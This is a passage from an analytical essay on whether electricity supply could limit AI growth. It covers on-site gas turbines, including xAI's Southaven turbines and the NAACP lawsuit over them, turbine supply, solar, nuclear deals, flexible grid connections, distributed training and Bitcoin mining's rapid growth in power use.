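A developer can avoid most of these delays by generating electricity on its own land. The industry calls this behind-the-meter generation, because the power never passes through the utility's meter. Works in Progress reports that 62% of data centers are considering off-grid power, either to open sooner or to improve reliability. If AI companies can get enough generators within a year or two, premise 3 is false no matter how slow the grid is.

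Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told McKenzie in *The AI energy bottleneck, with Tim Fist* that AI training suits this approach better than most computing, because a training run barely needs an internet connection. A developer can build wherever energy is available and link the site by fiber-optic cable, which Fist thinks is faster to build than a transmission line. He suggests that AI agents that work alone for hours might be just as flexible about location, and automated researchers would probably work that way.

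### Running a data center without the grid

On a large grid with hundreds of power plants, others can make up the lost power when one fails. An isolated data center has only its own generators, so it needs spares. Suppose a 100-megawatt site uses 20-megawatt turbines, each turbine works 95% of the time, and failures are independent. The site needs five working turbines for full power. The last column of the table assumes that the site can slow its chips to match whatever power is left.

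| Turbines installed | Hours a year below full power | Compute lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,982 | 5% |
| 6 | 287 | 0.7% |
| 7 | 33 | 0.08% |
| 8 | 3 | under 0.01% |

A data center that runs a bank's payment system would want seven or eight turbines. An AI company in a hurry could start with five and lose only 5% of its compute, since it can save a training run's progress and resume later. Larger sites also need proportionally fewer spares. A site that needs 25 turbines gets about the same reliability from 30 as the small site gets from seven, so its spares add 20% to the order rather than 40%. Failures aren't always independent, though, since a frozen gas line would stop every turbine at once.

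Training also makes a site's power use fluctuate. Thousands of chips compute and then pause together to exchange results, so demand can change by tens of megawatts within seconds. Turbines can't adjust that fast, so the frequency of the current drifts and protective equipment may shut the site down. Batteries can absorb these swings without storing much energy. Supplying 100 megawatts for ten seconds takes 0.28 megawatt-hours, about as much as four electric car batteries hold. Operators can also have the chips do pointless calculations during the pauses, which steadies demand but wastes electricity.

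A one-gigawatt plant that turns 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity burns about 0.2 billion cubic feet of gas a day. The United States produces more than 100 billion cubic feet a day, so fifty such plants would use about a tenth of it. Pipelines are more likely than gas supply to cause delays. The site needs a connection to a pipeline with spare capacity and a contract that guarantees gas in cold weather, when homes use the most. A long new pipeline can meet the same objections from landowners and regulators as a transmission line. Building near a gas field or a large existing pipeline avoids much of this but limits the choice of sites.

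The plant also needs a permit for its air pollution. Burning gas produces nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog, and at full power a one-gigawatt plant of this kind would release about 4 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year. In the United States, a large new plant normally needs this permit before construction starts, and federal law gives regulators up to a year to decide on a complete application.

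### Choosing a generator

The fastest generators to install are mostly small, while the most efficient gas plants are large. The table gives rough values for the main options. The fuel costs assume gas at $4 per million British thermal units and efficiencies of 60%, 40%, 45% and 50%, from top to bottom. The waits depend on the size of the order.

| Generator | Size of one unit | Fuel cost per megawatt-hour | Typical wait |
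|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy gas turbine, with a steam turbine that uses its waste heat | Hundreds of megawatts | $23 | 3–5 years |
| Small turbine derived from a jet engine | 30–60 MW | $34 | 1–3 years, or months if rented |
| Piston engine | 2–20 MW | $30 | 1–2 years |
| Fuel cell | Under 1 MW | $27 | Often under a year |
| Solar panels with batteries | Any | None | 1–2 years |

Heavy turbines are a poor fit for an isolated site because one failure can cut off hundreds of megawatts, and the only full backup is another heavy turbine. Piston engines start within minutes and come in small units, but a gigawatt site would need dozens or hundreds of them, all needing regular maintenance. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it. They produce very little smog, which makes permits easier to get, but they cost more to buy.

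Equipment adds about as much to the cost of power as fuel. If the owner pays 12% of the purchase price each year and the plant runs at 80% of capacity, every $1,000 per kilowatt adds about $17 to each megawatt-hour. Small turbines at $2,000 per kilowatt, including spares, would therefore generate power for about $68 per megawatt-hour, including fuel but not maintenance. That may well be more than grid power costs, but Fist estimates that chips make up about 80% of the total cost of an AI data center, so leaving the chips idle is far more expensive.

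### xAI in Memphis and Southaven

The best-known example of on-site power is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. When its first Memphis data center opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, enough for fewer than 6,000 H100s. Works in Progress reports that xAI installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines instead of waiting for a larger connection. The site ran partly off-grid for months. It was to switch to grid power once transmission upgrades were finished and keep the turbines for emergencies.

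Fist says the Memphis cluster has about 200,000 chips and needs about 400 megawatts, so the turbines could have supplied nearly all of its power, with few spares. Without them, xAI would have had a finished building with about 2% of the power it needed.

xAI then repeated the method on a larger scale. Its Colossus 2 data center is in Memphis, but the power plant is across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. According to the civil rights organization NAACP, xAI installed turbines there between August and December 2025 without air permits. By April 2026 the plant had at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts, as Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports. If most of them arrived in those five months, the plant grew by nearly 100 megawatts a month.

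Even so, 495 megawatts is about a third of what Colossus 2 now needs, assuming overhead adds a fifth to its 1,246 megawatts of IT power. The rest has to come from the grid or from turbines that xAI has added since April.

xAI could move this quickly because Mississippi's environmental regulator told it in July 2025 that the turbines would not need permits. The regulator considered them mobile, because each sat on a trailer, and temporary, because each would stay for less than 12 months. The NAACP sued in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which lets private groups enforce pollution rules. It wants pollution controls and civil penalties. Reports differ on how much pollution it alleges. Stan gives about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, while Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* gives more than 5,000.

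The federal government took xAI's side and claimed the power to end the case. On October 19, 2026, Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but not dismiss it, according to *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (The Dispute Index, 2026). The Justice Department also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government could end the case (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). On October 30, Brown rejected xAI's own request to dismiss the case. She ruled that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's federally approved rules and that the state regulator's opinion does not bind the court.

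The judge has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the company has also asked an appeals court to pause the case, arguing that the US military relies on its Grok model for targeting.

Losing the case could bring a penalty of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If a court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation every day for a year, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion. Hardware at xAI's first site cost $23 billion per gigawatt, and at that rate 495 megawatts could power about $11 billion of equipment. The maximum penalty would therefore be about a ninth of the cost of the equipment the company was able to switch on early, and courts often impose less.

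The dispute did little to slow xAI, whose turbines were in place months before anyone sued, but it may slow the next developer more. If putting turbines on trailers no longer exempts them from permitting, a company that follows the rules has to get a permit first, which could add as much as a year. That would still be much quicker than the usual wait for a new power plant on the grid.

xAI's method is also hard to copy at every site. Stargate, the campus that OpenAI and SoftBank are leading in Abilene, Texas, is in ERCOT's territory. It was under construction in June 2026 and is expected to draw 1.2 gigawatts at its peak. Supplying that peak entirely on site would take 66 turbines of the average size used at Southaven, or about 79 with a fifth extra as spares. Companies can rent existing turbines, but once those are taken, everyone else has to wait for new ones.

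### How many turbines AI can get

Three companies dominate the market for large gas turbines: GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi. GE Vernova had 55 GW of turbines on order or reserved in mid-2025 and 116 GW a year later. Jaffe (2026), in *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*, puts the backlog at 69 GW for Siemens Energy and 32 to 35 GW for Mitsubishi. Together, the three have about 220 GW to deliver, more than four times the world's current AI capacity.

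GE Vernova shipped 3 GW of gas turbines in the second quarter of 2026 and signed contracts for 20 GW. At that rate of shipment, it would need almost ten years to clear its 116 GW backlog. It can make up to 20 GW a year and plans to raise this to 30 GW in 2030. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that the company is taking reservations for delivery in 2031. Siemens Energy expects to deliver 15–16 GW this year, with a wait of about three years. Mitsubishi aims to double its 2024 capacity.

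Most of these turbines will go to other customers. Particle News reported in late 2025 that the largest cloud companies held about a third of GE Vernova's paid reservations. If the industry makes about 40 GW of turbines a year and a third go to AI, AI gets about 13 GW a year. Installing a fifth more capacity than needed, as spares, reduces that to about 11 GW of dependable power.

This rough estimate assumes that GE Vernova makes nearly as many turbines as it can and that Mitsubishi and smaller companies fill the gap to 40 GW. Some of the cloud companies' turbines may also go to ordinary power plants on the grid. But the estimate leaves out fuel cells, piston engines and many of the smaller turbines, which a developer in a hurry would try first.

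World AI capacity is growing by about 20 GW this year, so 11 GW of turbines would cover roughly half of the increase. If capacity kept growing 1.9-fold a year, it would grow by another 45 GW next year, and the same turbines would cover only a quarter of that.

The planned expansions in turbine production would help, but not enough to keep up with demand. If world output rises steadily to 60 GW a year in 2030 and AI companies still get a third, they would receive about 70 GW of turbines from 2027 to 2030, or a little under 60 GW after spares. The insurance broker Howden calculates that US data centers would need about 110 GW of off-grid power by 2030 to keep their share of grid capacity at 5%. According to Arshad, Howden itself considers this unlikely. Gas turbines could provide about half of the 110 GW.

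AI companies could instead take turbines from other buyers. This already happens to some extent. Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, says that so much capacity was going to data centers and the United States that customers with other uses postponed their decisions. A company could also pay an earlier buyer for its place in line. If AI companies got two thirds of all turbines, they could add about 22 GW of dependable power a year without any new turbine factories.

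GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, told investors on October 28 that orders and reservations had slowed (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer*). This could mean that AI companies need less power than they thought, or equally that the wait has become too long, since a customer who needs power in 2027 has little reason to reserve a turbine for 2031.

Slower orders also make it riskier for manufacturers to expand. An analyst cited by Jaffe says GE Vernova's growth to 30 GW depends on firmer future orders. A new factory takes many years to earn back its cost, while an AI company may care mostly about the next two years. Competition may ease the shortage a little. Patel (2026), in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*, reports that the shortage has brought the Italian manufacturer Ansaldo Energia back to the United States.

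### Solar panels and batteries

Solar power needs no turbine, pipeline or air permit. In Texas, where solar panels produce about 20% of their maximum output on average, a chip that uses one kilowatt around the clock, including its share of cooling and other equipment, needs 5 kilowatts of panels. These cost $500 at 10 cents a watt. A battery that can run the chip for 18 hours stores 18 kilowatt-hours and costs $3,600 at $200 per kilowatt-hour. Together, the panels and battery cost $4,100, about a fifth of the price of a $20,000 chip.

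This is too optimistic, mainly because 10 cents a watt buys only the panels. The owner also has to pay for frames, wiring, inverters and labor. If the whole installation costs $1 a watt, the total is $8,600, or 43% of the chip's price. With the same 12% annual charge, the electricity costs about $118 per megawatt-hour, compared with $56 at the lower price and about $68 for small gas turbines. But the panels would outlast several generations of chips, so comparing the total with one chip's price makes solar look worse than it is.

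The bigger problem is cloudy weather. Five kilowatts of panels produce 24 kilowatt-hours on an average day, which is what the chip uses, leaving nothing for battery losses. On a day with a third of the usual sunshine they produce 8, and the battery has to supply the other 16. A second day like that would stop the chip. The developer can add more panels and batteries, accept some lost days in winter, or keep gas generators for bad weather. Generators that run only occasionally burn little fuel, but the developer still has to buy them, so this option doesn't shorten the queue for turbines.

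A one-gigawatt site would need 5 GW of solar panels. At four acres per megawatt, they would cover 20,000 acres, or 31 square miles, an area about a third larger than Manhattan. West Texas has that much empty land, but many places where companies now build data centers do not. Training sites can be remote, so land probably does not limit this option.

The pace of construction might limit on-site solar power. The highest solar output on the Texas grid rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to 29.8 GW in September 2025, or by about 5.4 GW a year. At that pace, if all the state's solar builders switched to working on AI sites, they could supply about one new gigawatt site a year. Batteries on the Texas grid could deliver 8.6 GW in October 2025. If they could sustain that for two hours, they held about 17 gigawatt-hours, slightly less than the 18 that a single site would need. But the battery industry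 has grown very quickly, since Texas had almost no grid batteries in 2020.

### From the grid operator to the factory

Generating power on site avoids the interconnection queue but leaves several other causes of delay. The site still needs transformers, switchgear and electricians, all of which are scarce. Most of all, it needs generators, and a newly ordered heavy turbine would arrive too late for a two-year intelligence explosion.

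On-site power can still raise total supply considerably. New grid plants might support nearly 60 GW of additional AI capacity over three years. If on-site turbines added another 11 GW a year, all of it in the United States, US AI capacity would grow from about 25 GW to about 118 GW over the same period. That is growth of 68% a year, compared with 50% from the grid alone and 90% recently. With computation per watt rising 40% a year, US AI compute would grow by a factor of about 2.3 a year. If AI companies got two thirds of the world's turbines, capacity would grow 82% a year, close to the recent rate. The 68% and 82% figures are somewhat high, because a turbine that goes to a data center can't also go to one of the new gas plants on the grid.

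AI capacity would not keep growing at the recent rate for much longer, no matter who got the turbines. After three more years at that rate, the United States would have about 170 GW of AI capacity and would need roughly 150 GW more in the fourth year. Supplying that much power would take almost four times as many gas turbines as the world now makes in a year. With on-site generation, growth is therefore limited by equipment manufacturing instead of the grid, and AI companies get perhaps two or three more years of fast growth before they reach that limit.

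## Drawing on nuclear plants and spare grid capacity

An AI company that can't wait for a new power plant or turbine can try to use existing plants. The United States has about 97 GW of nuclear capacity, roughly four times what its AI data centers can draw, and many other power plants sit idle for much of the year.

Some of these routes divert existing power, and others add to the total supply. If a data center takes the output of a reactor that already serves homes and factories, other plants have to make up the difference. The total supply grows if a company pays to reopen a closed reactor or uses a plant in hours when it would have been idle. Both kinds of route count against premise 3, because chips run equally well on diverted power. But diversion raises prices or shrinks reserves for everyone else, so regulators restrict it.

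### A data center beside a reactor

Co-location means building a data center next to a power plant and connecting the two directly. Reactors suit this well because they run at nearly constant output. In the simplest version, the power stays behind the meter, which avoids most grid charges. In the front-of-the-meter version, the power passes through the grid, even if only for a short distance, and the data center pays grid charges like any other customer.

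Reactors close for several weeks every 18 to 24 months to refuel, and occasionally shut down without warning. A data center that relies on one must then shut down too, or draw power from the grid, using lines and spare plants that other customers have paid for.

In March 2024 Amazon paid Talen Energy $650 million for a data center campus beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The campus could draw up to 960 MW of the plant's 2.5 GW directly. The plant already had approval to supply 300 MW this way, and the grid operator PJM asked the federal regulator, FERC, to raise the limit to 480 MW. Two utilities objected that the arrangement could shift up to $140 million a year in grid costs to other customers. FERC rejected the request 2–1 in November 2024 because PJM had not shown that the plant needed special terms, and it upheld the decision in April 2025.

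Amazon and Talen then rewrote the deal in June 2025. Talen will now sell Amazon up to 1,920 MW through 2042, delivered through the grid. It planned to switch the campus to this arrangement in spring 2026 and to supply the full amount by 2032 at the latest. FERC's ruling changed who pays for the grid, but the new contract doubled the power Amazon could buy. Almost all of that power is diverted from other users, and the supply will grow slowly, by an average of less than 300 MW a year.

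Other developers had similar plans. According to Sidley's *FERC Charts a New Path for Large Load Co-Location in PJM*, nearly 8.5 GW of proposed co-located projects had asked for studies in PJM by November 2024. FERC began a review in February 2025, and in FERC's *Order On Show Cause Proceeding Directing Compliance Filings Establishing Paper Hearing* (2025), issued that December, it found PJM's rules unjust and unreasonable. It told PJM to offer co-located users new kinds of connection, which Mondaq's *FERC Mandates New Transmission Services to Accommodate Data Centers* explains:

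- With firm contract demand, the data center reserves a fixed amount of grid power, and PJM has no duty to supply more.
- With non-firm contract demand, it pays for grid power as needed, and PJM can refuse when the grid has none to spare.
- With interim non-firm service, a data center that wants an ordinary firm connection can start early and accept cuts until the grid upgrades are finished.

Interim service most helps companies that need power quickly, because under the old rules a large data center would probably have had to wait for every upgrade. But the order is much stricter about diverting power from existing plants. JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads* notes that an existing plant can't withdraw capacity from the grid until all the upgrades needed for reliability are in service, and that its owner must pay for them. Diverting power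 from a reactor that already serves the public is therefore no longer a quick way to avoid the wait.

FERC largely upheld the order in June 2026, but the rules for large users in PJM are still unsettled. On October 9, FERC rejected most of a PJM plan that would have cut power to large users that had not brought matching new generation. The commission thought the plan intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). On November 16, PJM filed a new proposal to study large users and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

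### Reopened reactors and new small ones

The United States is trying to reopen three closed nuclear plants with a combined capacity of 2.25 GW. ABC News' *US reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing demand, power data centers* (2026) reports that the Department of Energy is lending up to $4.4 billion for the work. The plants closed mainly because their electricity cost too much, and technology companies will now pay extra for it. No commercial reactor is known to have generated power again after its owner began to decommission it, so the reopening schedules are untested.

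The best known of the three is Three Mile Island's unit 1, which closed in 2019. (The 1979 accident was in unit 2.) Its owner, Constellation, renamed it the Crane Clean Energy Center, and Microsoft agreed in September 2024 to buy its power for 20 years. Constellation expects to return 835 MW to the grid in 2027 and says the work is ahead of schedule. *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finished its environmental review in September 2026. Constellation had also asked the NRC for an exemption and three license amendments that it needs to operate the reactor.

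Even a restarted reactor needs rights to connect to the grid. In June 2026, FERC let Constellation transfer 760 MW of these rights to the reactor from a plant in Philadelphia, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026). If the Philadelphia plant closes as a result, the region will gain much less than the reactor's 835 MW at times of peak demand.

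Google made a similar deal in October 2025 for most of the output of Duane Arnold, a 615 MW plant in Iowa that closed in 2020 after a storm damaged it. The owner, NextEra, aims to restart it by early 2029. The third plant, Palisades in Michigan, does not have a technology company as its main customer.

Together, the three restarts would cover about six weeks of growth in the world's AI capacity at the current rate. Few other closed US reactors are intact enough to reopen. Upgrades to running reactors can add some more power. World Nuclear News' *US government loan to support Constellation uprates* (2026) reports a conditional federal loan of up to $5 billion for such work at Constellation's plants.

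New small reactors will come too late for an intelligence explosion in this decade. Developers hope to make them cheaper than large reactors by building many identical units, partly in factories. The NRC (2026) issued its third construction permit of the year for an advanced reactor, so regulatory approval is getting easier. If building the reactors and getting permission to operate them takes another four to six years, the first will open between 2030 and 2032. Delays are likely, since the last two large reactors built in the United States opened about seven years late.

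The buyers' own targets for large amounts of power are even later. Google and the developer Kairos Power aim for 500 MW by 2035, less than half of what Colossus 2 can already draw. Amazon and the developer X-energy aim for more than 5 GW by 2039.

### Using the grid outside its peak hours

Spare grid capacity could supply much more power than nuclear deals, because utilities build grids to meet a few hours of extreme demand. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), a Duke University study, found that average demand on the largest US grids was only 53% of peak demand. A new data center that draws full power at all hours raises the peak, so the utility has to add lines or power plants. A data center that cuts back during the peak might connect without them. According to Works in Progress, a data center can't be large, quick to connect and firmly supplied all at once.

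The Duke researchers estimated how much flexible demand the existing system could take. They used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid areas that account for 95% of the country's peak demand. For each area, they assumed the system could serve no more than the highest summer and winter peaks in that period. They then modeled a new user with constant demand and calculated how much energy it would have to give up to keep total demand under those limits.

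Suppose an area's limit is 100 GW and the new users want 10 GW. The new users get all 10 when everyone else uses 85 GW, but have to cut back to 5 when everyone else uses 95 GW. The researchers adjusted the size of the new demand until these cuts added up to a chosen share of its yearly energy.

| Share of the new users' energy lost | New demand the grid could take | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
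|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

In the study, new users can draw on the 76 GW if they accept power cuts spread over 85 hours a year. In 88% of those hours, they keep at least half of their power. Works in Progress and Epoch AI both describe the 76 GW as available to users who disconnect for 22 hours a year, which is misleading because the cuts would total 22 hours (0.25% of 8,760) only if every cut were complete.

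Either way, AI companies would lose very little. If a gigawatt of AI hardware costs $23 billion and lasts four years, each hour of complete shutdown wastes about $660,000 worth of hardware, so 22 hours a year would waste about $14 million. The site could instead keep running on its own batteries or backup generators. Works in Progress cites a price of $1,300 per kilowatt for four-hour batteries, or $1.3 billion for a one-gigawatt site, which would add about 6% to the cost of the hardware.

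### How much of the 76 GW is real

The 76 GW figure is an upper estimate because the study leaves out transmission and how quickly plants can start and change their output. Norris and colleagues say their results are therefore not an accurate estimate of how much demand the system could take, and that the country will still need new plants and lines.

The limits are also doubtful in spring and autumn. The study applies the summer limit to April, May, September and October, but many power plants close for maintenance in those months because demand is low, so a grid that could serve 100 GW in July may be unable to do so in April. The results are also averages over nine years, which hide the fact that a data center would face far more cuts in a year with a severe winter storm than in a mild one.

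The study counts only capacity that has already met a real peak. Including the reserves that utilities keep beyond that would raise the estimate. But reserves are shrinking in PJM, the grid with the most headroom, which could take 18 GW of the 98 GW at 0.5% curtailment. By September 2026, PJM had fallen short of its reserve target as data centers grew, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*. Data centers that have opened since 2024 have also used up part of the headroom.

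New grid plants and on-site turbines might raise US AI capacity from about 25 GW to 118 GW in three years. Flexible connections that used half of the 76 GW would add another 38 GW, bringing the total to 156 GW. That is growth of 84% a year, close to the recent 90%. Utilities would have to approve such connections quickly, and few have done so at scale. ERCOT created an interim process in 2022 for large users who wanted to connect within two years, and the California utility PG&E has a pilot program called Flex Connect.

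### What AI sites can switch off

Google has already cut its data centers' power use during grid stress by postponing non-urgent computing tasks. Norris and colleagues list cases in Oregon, Nebraska, the southeastern United States, Europe and Taiwan. These cases show that a large operator can do this reliably, although much of the postponed work was probably ordinary computing rather than AI.

In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, software from the startup Emerald AI cut the power use of a 256-chip cluster running AI jobs by 25% for three hours while electricity demand was high. It slowed or paused only the jobs whose users had agreed to wait. The cluster drew a few hundred kilowatts at most, so the trial is weak evidence about a gigawatt site, where a sudden change in demand could itself disturb the grid.

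In the Duke study, a 25% cut by the new users would also be too small in 40% of the affected hours. In those hours, a site that can't cut more deeply would need batteries or generators.

How much a site can cut its power use depends on what it is running. Training runs, experiments, tests of finished models and the generation of training data can all wait a few hours. Customers' requests need prompt answers, but a company can send them to a data center in another region. Automated researchers don't serve customers, so pausing them for an afternoon would do little harm. A site devoted to AI research should therefore be more flexible than one that runs a chatbot.

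### One training run on 23 sites

The spare capacity at any one location is usually too small for the largest AI sites. The most that Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* found at one location in October 2025 was about 800 MW, at a gas plant in Maryland that generates only 2% of the electricity it could in a year. The study therefore examines whether a developer could split a single 10 GW training run across 23 locations from Illinois to Georgia, each with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity.

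Each site would have a copy of the model and process its own share of each batch of training data. It would then calculate how the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) should change. The sites would exchange and combine these results, then make the same changes to every copy before starting the next batch. Developers already use this method, called data parallelism, inside single data centers.

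The exchange has to be fast because it happens about 1.8 million times, once per batch. In a 100-day run, that leaves 4.8 seconds for each batch. Epoch AI allows the exchange to take 5% of that, or about a quarter of a second, so that the run lasts at most five days longer than it would on one site.

Its hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, one set of changes to them is about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits). A link that carries 6 petabits a second would send this in 0.19 seconds. Light takes another 0.024 seconds to travel through the 4,800 km of fiber, so the total is just under the target. At 60 megabits a second, a typical home upload speed, the same transfer would take more than seven months.

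Epoch AI estimates that the network would need about $290 million of fiber and $120 million of switches, which together add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centers. Nvidia has already shown that the method works at a smaller scale by training a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centers 1,000 km apart.

The power supply is a weaker part of the plan than the network. Epoch AI concedes that these plants would probably not be ready to supply so much capacity. Plants built to run for a few days a year often burn more fuel per unit of electricity, and their air permits may limit their hours. The 10 GW also overlaps with the Duke study's headroom, so adding the two would double-count some capacity.

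Epoch AI expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts before they spread training this widely. A single site has fewer links that can fail, needs permits from fewer governments and can run any future training method, including ones that exchange far more data. But if utilities refuse to supply such sites, developers can spread training across many smaller ones, and Epoch AI concludes that power is unlikely to slow the growth of AI much.

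Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, takes the opposite view of training, rating it the hardest AI work to move because its chips must stay closely synchronized. He rates batch work the easiest because it can wait. His ratings are qualitative, while Epoch AI calculated the delay for a specific network. Epoch AI's case is therefore stronger for a developer willing to lay dedicated fiber, but Cruzes is right when there is no such fiber.

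### Why research is easier to spread

Automated research would need much less of this coordination. Most of the work consists of separate experiments, and one in Iowa doesn't have to exchange anything with one in Ohio until it is finished. The AI researchers can run wherever there are enough chips for one copy of the model. The sites would mostly send each other code, results and an occasional new model. Even a model with 72 trillion parameters would take only about 20 minutes to copy over a link of one terabit per second, which is a tiny fraction of the capacity that the training run needs.

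A laboratory could therefore run a gigawatt of research on twenty 50 MW sites, if it could find enough of them. Sites of that size are easier to connect, and many more places have enough spare capacity for them. If one site had to cut its power for two hours, the others could keep running. Final training runs seem to take less than a quarter of research compute, so most of a laboratory's research could in principle move to small sites.

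Large experiments are the exception. If small experiments turn out to be poor predictors of large ones, a laboratory will still need very large sites or a network like Epoch AI's.

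## Bitcoin mining as a precedent for fast growth in electricity demand

Bitcoin mining runs on many scattered sites, most far smaller than a leading AI data center. Its power demand grew from about a third of a gigawatt at the end of 2016 to more than 20 GW, and in 2021 much of the mining moved to other countries within months. It is probably the best example of computer operators obtaining gigawatts of power faster than anyone could build power plants for them, so it counts against premise 3.

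Mining adds transactions to Bitcoin's public ledger and creates new coins. Miners use computers to guess the solution to a puzzle, and about every ten minutes the first to find it wins a fixed number of coins plus some fees. The puzzle gets harder as more machines join, so extra machines only take a share of the coins from other miners. When the coin price rises, miners buy more machines until the cost, mostly electricity, uses up the gain. In early 2020, the reward was 12.5 coins, or about 657,000 coins a year. At a little under $10,000 each, they were worth roughly $6 billion, enough to buy 120 TWh at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. *Recent Developments in Blockchain Technology and their Impact on Energy Consumption* (2021) gives 120 TWh as the upper limit on Bitcoin's annual electricity use at that time and 60 TWh as the lower limit. Miners stay below the upper limit because they also have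 to pay for machines.

### From a third of a gigawatt to more than 20

Nobody can meter the whole network, so researchers estimate its power use from its computing rate, the number of guesses per second. They infer that rate from the difficulty of the puzzles and how quickly miners solve them. The best-known estimate is the Cambridge Bitcoin Electricity Consumption Index, described in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*. The centre's researchers list more than 100 models of mining machine and keep those that would earn at least the cost of their electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. They average the energy these machines use per guess, giving newer models more weight, then multiply by the computing rate and add 10% for cooling and other overhead.

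*Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024), a study by the US Energy Information Administration, gives an estimate of 19.0 GW for Bitcoin mining's electricity demand at the end of January 2024, with bounds of 9.1 and 44.0 GW. The lower bound assumes that every miner uses the most efficient machine, and the upper bound assumes that every miner uses the least efficient machine that is still profitable.

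The actual error is probably much smaller. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) surveyed 49 companies with almost half of the network's computing rate. The survey implied consumption of 138.2 TWh a year in June 2024, close to the index's estimate of 137.4 TWh. The match is partly luck. The surveyed machines were 11% less efficient than the index assumed, which raised the survey estimate, but that estimate appears to leave out overhead, which would lower it.

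The table converts yearly consumption into average gigawatts. The 2016 and 2018 figures come from ChemistryViews, which reports estimates from *The Carbon Footprint of Bitcoin* (Stoll, Klaaßen and Gallersdörfer, 2018), a study that used data from machine manufacturers. The 2020 figure comes from *Economic estimation of Bitcoin mining’s climate damages*. The other figures come from Cambridge. They include a 2019 reading in CoinGeek's *Cambridge index tracks Bitcoin energy consumption in real time*, revised figures for 2021 and 2022 in *Bitcoin electricity consumption* (Neumueller, 2023), and a preliminary figure for 2025 in TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix*.

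| Period | Power |
|---|---|
| End of 2016 | 0.3 GW |
| Late 2018 | 5.2 GW |
| July 2019 | 6.1 GW |
| 2020 average | 8.6 GW |
| 2021 average | 10.2 GW |
| 2022 average | 10.9 GW |
| 2023 average | 13.7 GW |
| March 2024 | 20.5 GW |
| June 2024 | 15.8 GW |
| December 2024 | 20.9 GW |
| December 2025 | 21.7 GW |

Bitcoin mining's electricity demand grew fastest in percentage terms while it was small. It roughly quadrupled each year between the end of 2016 and late 2018, which added only about 2.5 GW a year. It then took another six years to quadruple again. If it had kept quadrupling every year, it would have passed 300 GW by the end of 2021.

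The largest increase in gigawatts came between June 2023 and March 2024, when the network went from about 13.5 GW to 20.5 GW. Some of that increase was probably old machines that miners switched back on when the coin price rose. Miners switched machines off in April 2024, when the reward halved, as it does about every four years. By June the network was using nearly 5 GW less, but by December it had regained all of it. The average over several years is therefore a better guide to how quickly miners found new connections. From January 2021 to December 2024 the network grew by 11 GW, a little under 3 GW a year.

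### Mining in the United States

EIA estimated in February 2024 that Bitcoin mining used between 0.6% and 2.3% of US electricity, or 25 to 91 TWh a year (an average of about 3 to 10 GW). It based this on Cambridge's range for mining worldwide and assumed that 38% of that electricity was used in the United States. EIA also identified 137 US mining sites and found maximum power figures for 101 of them, totaling 10.3 GW. If those 101 sites ran at 80% of their maximum, they would use about 70 TWh a year, toward the top of the estimated range.

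EIA's site-by-site total of mining power may be too high. *The Environmental Burden of the United States' Bitcoin Mining Boom* cites an earlier EIA estimate of 3 to 4 GW for all 137 sites in March 2023, and the 34 large mines it studied totaled 3.9 GW. EIA counted the power that sites said they might use, which could include expansions that never happened. EIA planned to resolve this with a mandatory survey but discontinued it.

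Many proposed mining projects were also never built. EIA reports that ERCOT had requests for 41 GW of new mining capacity, of which 9 GW had approved planning studies. At the end of 2025, Bitcoin miners worldwide used only about half of the 41 GW requested in Texas.

### The 2021 ban in China

Until 2021, most mining took place in China. Many miners there moved with the seasons, using cheap hydropower in Sichuan and Yunnan from May to October and coal power in Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia for the rest of the year. In May and June 2021, Chinese authorities ordered mines to close. The network's computing rate fell by about half between mid-May and early July, then returned to its previous peak by December.

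By August, the United States had about 35% of the network, Kazakhstan 18% and Russia 11%. If the network needed around 10 GW both before and after the ban, about 5 GW shut down and came back within half a year. Some miners resumed in secret in China, which had about a fifth of the network again by 2022, or roughly 2 GW, so miners found about 3 GW in other countries. This estimate is rough, partly because newer machines needed less power for the same computing rate.

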